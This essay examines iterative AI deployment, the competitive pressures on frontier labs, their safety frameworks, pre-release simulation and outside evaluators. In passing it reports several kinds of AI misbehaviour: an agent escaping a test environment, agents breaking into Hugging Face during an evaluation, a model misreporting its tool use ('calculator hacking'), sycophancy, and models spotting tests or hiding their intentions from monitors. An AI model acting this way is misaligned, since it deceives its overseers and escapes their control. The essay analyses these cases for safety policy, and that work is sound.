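In their public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releasing more capable models, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* quotes a longer passage, in which they accept that delivering such systems safely will take an enormous amount of basic work. Their promise was about release dates, but Leike had complained about how the company divided its computing resources and attention.

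Leike's complaint weakens OpenAI's claim about learning, although he was not attacking iterative deployment, and a company can neglect alignment research whether or not it releases its models. Millions of users can expose a model's faults, but this makes the next model safer only if researchers have the time and computing power to work out why the faults arose. A company short of both would still earn revenue from a release, but it would miss many of the lessons.

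### Telling the motives apart

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, takes a more moderate view than most critics in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He supported releasing models under the conditions of early 2025, given proper precautions. But he considered OpenAI's policy "primarily a business case, the same as everyone else's", and thought it "essentially a coincidence" that safety favoured it too. He expected the coincidence to end at what he calls a phase change, when a new model's abilities defeat precautions that worked on earlier ones. He thought iterative deployment could be great if and only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop.

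OpenAI's argument for releasing models may be correct even if the company profits from releasing them, though some versions of the criticism make this easy to miss. Seatbelt manufacturers have a financial reason to praise seatbelts, and seatbelts still save lives. To show that OpenAI's argument is wrong, a critic has to find the faulty premise. The motive does affect how far outsiders should trust OpenAI's judgement that the benefits of a release outweigh the harm, since they should give that judgement less weight if the company earns money by releasing. It also helps predict what OpenAI will do when the profitable choice and the safe one are different.

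Routine releases give almost no information about whether a developer is motivated by safety or money. Suppose one developer cares only about safety and another only about money. Both would release a harmless and popular model, so an observer who sees the release learns nothing about which developer it is. But if a model's safety is in doubt, the first developer might hold it back 80% of the time and the second only 20%. A delay should then multiply the observer's odds that the developer cares about safety by four. These numbers are invented, and a real company has mixed motives, but the example shows why outsiders should look for decisions that go against a developer's commercial interests.

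Political scientists call such decisions costly signals. *Decoding Intentions*, which CSET published in October 2023, applied the idea to AI. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI board member, co-wrote it. It defined costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to follow through. Some are public promises that are embarrassing to break, and others involve spending, either at the start or in instalments.

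Toner and her co-authors saw OpenAI's detailed public account of GPT-4's risks as an attempt at such a signal, but thought it had largely failed because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had quietly launched four months earlier as a "research preview". The chatbot's success alarmed other technology companies, some of which shortened their safety and ethics reviews to catch up, and this overshadowed OpenAI's message about care. The paper contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released a similar product. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said the choice had a clear business cost and lost the company the lead in consumer AI.

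The ChatGPT launch is weaker evidence about OpenAI's motives than about its effect on others. Brockman recalls that staff expected a quiet launch, which agrees with the paper's description, and an unplanned success is poor evidence of a commercial plan. OpenAI's behavior once it had a very profitable product, and more to lose by being cautious, is better evidence of its motives.

Caution can also be good for business. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a paper on how AI companies can show good intentions, lists "fakeability" among the problems, meaning how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Alexander quotes the writer Brian Chau, who thinks OpenAI's warnings about its own technology serve to make it sound exciting. If Chau is right, outsiders can learn little from warnings and brief delays, but three kinds of decision would be harder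 to fake.

The most informative sign would be slower training of frontier models, which would give society the waiting time that Alexander wanted without making each step larger. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them. So far, OpenAI appears to be speeding up. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that its researchers were running more experiments per person in mid-August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, and that AI agents had taken over much of the work of fixing researchers' technical problems. Some of those experiments may have concerned safety, and OpenAI stresses that people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

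The next best evidence is a delay that costs OpenAI money. That same August, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra and paused some other model work over safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), while Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Altman said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety. Toner, by then a former board member, called the pause a positive sign. The decision looks expensive, since OpenAI was preparing to go public and a close rival was not pausing, and it counts against the view that OpenAI's caution is only talk. It may also have had a business purpose. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

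The third kind of decision is to withdraw a model that people are paying for. OpenAI did something similar in August 2025, when it moved ChatGPT's users from GPT-4o and other models to the new GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how users complained, some because the change had disrupted their work, and how OpenAI then apologized and retreated. OpenAI was replacing old products with a newer one, so it wasn't giving up income for safety, but the episode shows how strongly users resist losing a model they like. OpenAI would have found it harder still to withdraw a model without a replacement because of a danger that most users could not see.

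How much can be inferred from any of these decisions depends on how close the company's competitors are. A company that delays or withdraws a model while rivals are close may lose customers permanently. A developer with a secure lead would lose some income for a while, but its customers would have nothing comparable to switch to. The same delay would therefore cost it less and be weaker evidence that it cared about safety.

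## The view that competition sets the pace of release

If a developer with a secure lead loses less by delaying a release, it may also delay more often. This idea is central to a third view of iterative deployment, which the heads of some AI companies partly share. On this view, developers release models when they do because a competitor would otherwise release first. People who hold it expect a company without rivals to slow down, and perhaps to keep its best models in the laboratory, whereas critics who stress money expect such a company to go on selling.

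The prediction that a developer without competitors would release models more slowly is different from the prediction that it would withhold its best ones. Rivals might bring every release forward by a year even if the developer would have released each model anyway. There is plenty of evidence that competition hurries developers, but it doesn't by itself show that a developer with a secure lead would stop releasing its best work.

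### The slower path Hassabis wanted

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described what he would have done without the race. According to McDowell's (2026) account of a conversation at Stanford, he pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. The plan did not include a stage between those two steps when the public would use unfinished general AI.

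In Huge Conversations' April 2026 interview *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*, Cleo Abram reminded Hassabis that he had said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer if he'd had his way. He replied that he had wanted the best scientists to work together in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and make sure they understood each step towards AGI. He thought this might have taken a decade or two longer.

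Hassabis's preferred path would still have brought the public benefits from AI in the meantime, but without iterative deployment. He wanted to build many narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and use them to look for cures, energy sources and materials. DeepMind ran AlphaFold on nearly all the proteins known to science, about 200 million of them, and put the results in a free database. Biologists gained a great deal from this but learned little about living with general AI.

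After ChatGPT, he said, everyone was locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", and rivalry between the United States and China added to the pressure. Yet he accepts most of OpenAI's case for gradual release. He likes that the public can use AI that is perhaps three to six months behind what the laboratories have. He thinks people should try AI in steps rather than encounter AGI all at once, and that developers can't fully understand a system until millions of people have tested it. His position suggests that a developer can believe all this and still wish that general AI had stayed in the laboratory.

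His account is weaker evidence about a secure leader than it appears, because he was imagining scientists who cooperate, not one company far ahead of the rest. He also said the leading laboratories had been slow to release chatbots because they knew the flaws of their language models so well that they didn't realise people would find them useful. ChatGPT's success started a race, but the laboratories also learned from it how much people wanted chatbots. A secure leader today would know this, and so would have a reason to sell chatbots that DeepMind did not see before 2022.

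### Rules that mention rivals

Hassabis was describing a world that never existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put in writing how competitors may affect their decisions.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and reduced its risk levels to two. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. Much as before, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at either level, and must also have them while it develops a Critical model. The *Preparedness Framework* applies the rule on development "irrespective of deployment plans", so the rule covers a Critical model that OpenAI never releases.

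The clause about rivals applies if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI writes that in that case "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

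Under the clause, how strong OpenAI's safeguards must be depends partly on its rivals. It sets no release date, and OpenAI can't invoke it merely because a rival is about to finish a model. The reasoning seems to be that once a dangerous capability is available with weak protection, a second, better protected model adds little danger.

Critics drew broader conclusions from the clause. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, wrote that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, told them that the race to the bottom was speeding up. Marcus's conclusion goes well beyond the clause, which allows an exception only under several conditions. But OpenAI itself would judge whether most of those conditions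 were met. The clause would also work badly if every developer adopted it, because each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company without breaking its own rules.

The Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force. In a separate document published in May 2026, on complying with new laws in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

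If OpenAI had a secure lead, it could not use the clause, because no rival would have released a comparable system. Its full requirements would then apply. They might delay a release until the safeguards were ready, but they would not be a reason to withhold a model once it was well protected.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in tying its promises to competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put the required protections in place before the models reached the next level of capability. It gave up that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

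In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

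*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who pushed for the change, says that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The essay concedes that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that its old promise was firmer.

In version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

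| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay development and deployment until it does |
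| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close, and some cannot make a strong argument for safety | No specific promise to delay, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic promises that when it leads, it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a rival caught up, Anthropic would be free to proceed even if it still could not make the argument for safety. Its training and release decisions therefore both depend on rivals, whereas OpenAI's clause affects only the safeguards OpenAI requires.

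This is the best written evidence for the competition view, since Anthropic promises to act differently when it is ahead. But it promises only to wait until it has a good argument that the risk is under control, after which it may release the model. The delay also covers development, so the public need not fall further behind the company. A leader that kept this promise could still practise iterative deployment, only more slowly.

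Defenders of the companies can reply that a rule about rivals shows only that rivals influence a company's decisions. Without them, the company might release models later but still release them. OpenAI's safeguards apply by default, and a rival can only trigger an exception. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so a close rival doesn't oblige it to continue.

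The reply is right that the rules show rivals can change how much protection a developer requires and how long it waits. But it would be equally wrong to treat the rules as evidence that releases would continue, because both policies set conditions for going ahead and neither requires the company to release anything. A company with a secure lead could keep a model in-house for years, with suitable protections, without breaking either policy.

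### What each company will do alone

The companies' leaders have also said how far they will slow down if their rivals do not. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on superintelligence, a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his second essay on slowing AI development.

Altman and Brockman want developers to show they have enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they argue the rules must be shared so that cautious laboratories are not left behind. They also point out that OpenAI acted alone in September, "at a real competitive cost", when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin notes that they don't say in their post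 where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

In the same month as that pause, Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Yet an article by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) is headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If safety alone determined OpenAI's pace, the company might seem not to need anyone else's help to slow down.

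It may still want that help because it fears losing customers and influence to less cautious rivals, or because it believes its own restraint achieves little if others build the same dangerous systems. The second reason is about safety, and it is close to the one Anthropic gives for changing its policy. Both reasons would be much weaker for a company with a secure lead. No rival could take its place soon, and if it held back, nobody else would build the same system for some time.

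Amodei was more specific about what his company would do. In September he had argued, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In the November essay he announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for anyone else:

- It has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
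- It is delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. This moves the start from November to January, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

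The six-week delay is mainly for improving the model's alignment and protecting its weights. Amodei called it "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead but only about 6% of a two-year lead. By this reasoning, a developer with a secure lead could delay much longer and stay ahead, although it might not choose to.

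The difference between Anthropic's voluntary waiting period and the one Amodei wants in law gives a rough idea of how much competition limits the company. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, but Amodei would like the law to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, about four to six times as long, with an agency able to extend it. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment and a first small step, and a company risks little by recommending a strict law that may never pass.

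In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the voluntary wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days would then add up to 84 days. Häggström also rejects waiting longer only if competitors do, arguing that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever others are doing.

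In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On this view, competitors include governments, so an American company could be years ahead of its domestic rivals and still not feel that its lead was secure.

Amodei's measures could have different effects on public access to new models. The 14-day rule keeps a new model out of Anthropic's capability research for two weeks. If the pause on general release lasted much longer than that, the company would be building on models that most people had never used. But the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would restrict only research on future models, so a developer could release a model to the public before its own researchers could use it to build the next one.

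Anthropic also helps create the pressure it describes. Amodei says his company has more influence on others to adopt safer practices when it leads, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy makes other companies race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even the best safety practices on offer badly inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company close behind the leader could set much the same example, and such a company would not push the frontier forward as hard.

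### Arguments over private frontier models

People who worry about AI disagree about whether it would be good for a company with a secure lead to keep its best models to itself.

The main argument for slower release is that it would gain time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes, with approval, how the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside their companies while staff tested and refined them. In August 2025, for instance, OpenAI had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. The article suggests using these delays as an "adaptation buffer" in which cybersecurity firms get early access. OpenAI has proposed something similar for operators of critical infrastructure.

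Time helps only if the developer uses it for safety, and the same article gives a commercial reason for keeping models private. A model that can do the work of engineers and researchers is valuable to the company that has it, and selling access would give competitors the same help. Competition therefore pushes a company both to release models that customers want and to withhold models that would speed up its rivals' research. As AI becomes better at research, the pressure to withhold may grow, so more competitors would not necessarily mean earlier releases.

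According to AI Frontiers, the public, policymakers and outside auditors cannot see the dangers of models that a company keeps private. A faulty or sabotaged model could also pass on its defects if the company used it to build the next one. Releasing a model would let many people discover what it could do, but would not fully solve the problem, since customers don't see how a company uses its models internally.

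Theft is a further danger. A foreign government that wants to reach the frontier rather than follow it has to steal a model before its release. Selling access would not protect the weights, which the company holds either way, but a stolen model is worth more while nobody outside the company has anything comparable. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that Google had aligned Gemini 2.5 with only the second of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. The fifth is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining while it improves the security of its weights addresses this danger directly, before any decision about release.

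Better security offers less protection against concentrated power. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company might gain power through its private models without anyone outside noticing. OpenAI's leaders share part of this fear, and Altman repeated it in an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

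In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting even a cautious company decide how fast AI should develop. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. His objection would be stronger against a company without rivals, because people who disagreed with its decisions could not turn to a competitor.

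Outside inspection could reduce the secrecy without a public release. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, and he wants the law to require them at other companies. They could warn governments about a dangerous private model, or confirm that a developer was using a delay for safety work. But their presence would not let anyone else use the model, and the company would still decide who benefited from it.

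## Whether the lessons of release can be learned without releasing

OpenAI's main safety reason for releasing models is that users reveal faults that its tests miss. If a developer with a secure lead could find the same faults in private, it could no longer say that it had to release one model to make the next one safe. It could still argue that release helps society adapt and gives more people access.

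### What OpenAI learned from users

In March 2022 OpenAI compared the misuse it had expected from its language models with the misuse it had found since opening its API in 2020. It had designed its rules and detection systems mainly to address misleading political content written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. It then stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and role-playing racist fantasies.

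OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater danger.

OpenAI also used what it learned from one release to improve the next, which is how iterative deployment is supposed to work. It found that academic tests often didn't reflect the abuse it was seeing from users, so it built its own classifiers for hateful, erotic and violent text and used them to filter training data.

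But OpenAI could have learned most of this through gated access, without a general release. It ran the pilot study with a small number of customers, and it had only recently dropped its waiting list when it published these lessons. OpenAI also gave no figures for how common each kind of misuse was, and it could describe only the misuse it had detected, so its account can't establish that the influence campaigns it had feared were rare.

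Three years later, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Users exposed the fault, which OpenAI had not caught in testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

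OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

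Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got it seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the test results over their impressions.

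The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had seen problems with the model's behavior, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block launches over faults in a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

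Releasing the update exposed the model's flattery, and OpenAI could reverse it quickly because the model ran on its own servers. But OpenAI could have found the flattery in private. Staff had been discussing the risk for some time, testers had noticed that something was wrong, and a test for sycophancy would probably have confirmed it. The A/B test, itself a small release to real users, was misleading because it measured what people liked, the same signal that had distorted the training.

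OpenAI learned that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less a year before. No tester could have told the company this, but it would have learned it just as well from people using the previous version of GPT-4o. A developer can follow changes in people's habits by watching them use any reasonably good model, even an older one.

### Replaying old conversations

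In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a method for getting some of this evidence before a release. Deployment Simulation places an unreleased model in real conversations that people had with an earlier one and examines what it would have replied. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
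2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another AI model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies that fail is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in the same way after release.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with it and compare the results with the forecast.

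They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

OpenAI researchers tested whether the simulation could predict if nine kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment and extremism, would become more or less common across three changes of model, which gave them 27 cases. It was correct in 92% of the 13 cases in which the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported more broadly that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time. The researchers compared the results with those from OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", past conversations chosen because they made a model misbehave.

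| Cases counted | Correct with Deployment Simulation | Correct with challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| All 27 cases | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

A developer deciding whether to release a model can't know which rates will change by that much, so 74% is closer to the accuracy it should expect. The sample is also small, and nine of the 13 cases come from releases the researchers studied in retrospect. Only the four cases from GPT-5.4 tested forecasts fixed before the researchers looked at the outcomes, and all four were correct. The one miss was sexual content from GPT-5.2, where the simulation predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

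Predicting exact rates is harder than predicting their direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 7. For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last, which is also when a developer most needs a warning.

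The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They later showed that their audit would have found the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, although it is only one example of a fairly common fault.

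Replayed conversations do have a clear advantage over conventional tests, which models can often recognise. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests from a mixture of transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Private testing can therefore come close to real use in this respect, if the developer has real conversations to replay.

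The method still misses several kinds of danger. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a failure, while a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have about ten failures daily. The failures would occur after release, but somebody would still have to notice them, and by then they would have hurt people.

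Because the new model writes only one reply, the simulation also can't show how a person and a model influence each other over weeks. It would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which was visible in single replies, if somebody had told the graders to look for it, but it would not have shown what happened to a user who kept taking the model's advice. Some checks depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and they would fail if future models learned to hide their intentions there.

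Simulation has similar limits in ordinary business. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that engineers at the digital bank Nubank screen customer-service agents with simulated conversations, and can run a batch of 100 in under ten minutes. The agents get artificial responses during these tests and don't change anything in the bank's systems, so the engineers can't see the lasting effects of an agent's actions. According to the paper, Nubank uses simulation to choose what to try, but still relies on results with live customers to decide what to deploy.

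### What would happen if releases stopped

Deployment Simulation spares the public some of the testing of a new model, but it relies on conversations people have already had with earlier models. If a developer stopped releasing models altogether, those conversations would start to go out of date.

An experiment with public data suggests how much accuracy forecasts would lose if they relied on older conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. With WildChat, the researchers correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, when guessing would have been right about half the time. Conversations about two years old therefore gave less accurate forecasts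 but were still useful. Age may not explain the whole difference, because WildChat's users volunteered to share their chats in exchange for free access and may never have resembled ChatGPT's wider public.

Most of the largest forecasting errors arose because the simulated system differed from the real one, rather than because the conversations were old. Without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A developer can fix those differences by improving its software, without releasing anything.

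These results all come from chatbots that people used in broadly similar ways. The researchers warn that the results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. A person's 2023 request for GPT-4 to improve a paragraph doesn't show what they would ask of an agent that can run a business for a month. Replaying that request would barely test the agent's new abilities. The conversations could therefore go out of date after a single large advance, or remain useful for years if progress was slow.

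A company with a secure lead could avoid much of this problem by continuing to sell an older model while keeping its best one private. It would receive new conversations every day, including ones that involve new slang, new scams and new kinds of personal dependence, and could replay them with the private model. The company would lose little of what Deployment Simulation offers now, but the public would fall further behind.

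The developer's own staff could supply conversations too. OpenAI replayed 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used coding agents built on GPT-5.4, to predict how GPT-5.5 would behave in the same work. An unreleased agent could do real damage during such a test, so another model imitated the responses of the software the agent was trying to use. When the imitating model had enough background information, including a copy of the code as it had been at the time, a judging model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the way programmers at an AI company use a model is a poor guide to how teenagers, patients or fraudsters would use it.

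The developer could not replace the last of the five steps, comparing its forecasts with reality. OpenAI knows that it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21 because it released GPT-5.4 and counted the cases. A developer that sold only an older model could check its forecasts for that model, but not for the newer one it kept private. Some changes also appear only while a model is in service. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those months.

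### Letting outsiders in

If the evidence stays inside the company, other people have to trust the company's reading of it. OpenAI has acknowledged that outside researchers generally can't see the most informative evidence about how models behave, because user conversations are private. Before its own models reach the public, it now plans to let a few outsiders examine them more closely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will work inside the company:

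- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such attempts, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
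- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Assessors like these can find things that customers never would, such as a training method that rewards deception, and they can start looking before a model is finished. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this happened long before there was a final version for outsiders to test. A policy about public release can't prevent harm that a model does during development.

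The assessors will see less than Altman led people to expect in September, when he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them, unless OpenAI approved that employee in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

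According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and controls the content of its report, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it may not publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

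The public loses little from that restriction while OpenAI releases its models soon after building them. If a developer stopped releasing its best models, the restriction would cover every frontier model, and Transluce could tell the public only about older systems. Assessors would be a much better substitute for release if they could publish their conclusions about private models without revealing technical secrets.

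The current projects are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier models.

Competition helped to bring the assessors in. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made his promise in response to a similar one from Anthropic. Government may also have mattered, since OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling commitments it made under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz is pleased with the choice of assessors and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but thinks the company has fallen well short of Altman's promise. A developer with no close rival would feel less pressure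 to be open. Unless a law required it to keep its assessors, it might drop them when it stopped releasing models, just as they became more important.

### When there may be no second try

Private tests and public releases prepare a developer for the next system only if that system resembles the last, as OpenAI assumes it will. John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, considers the possibility that it won't in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. He grants that engineers in most fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and argues that if this works for AI alignment, humanity will probably survive. He concludes that the futures in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where trial and error has failed, so people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on those.

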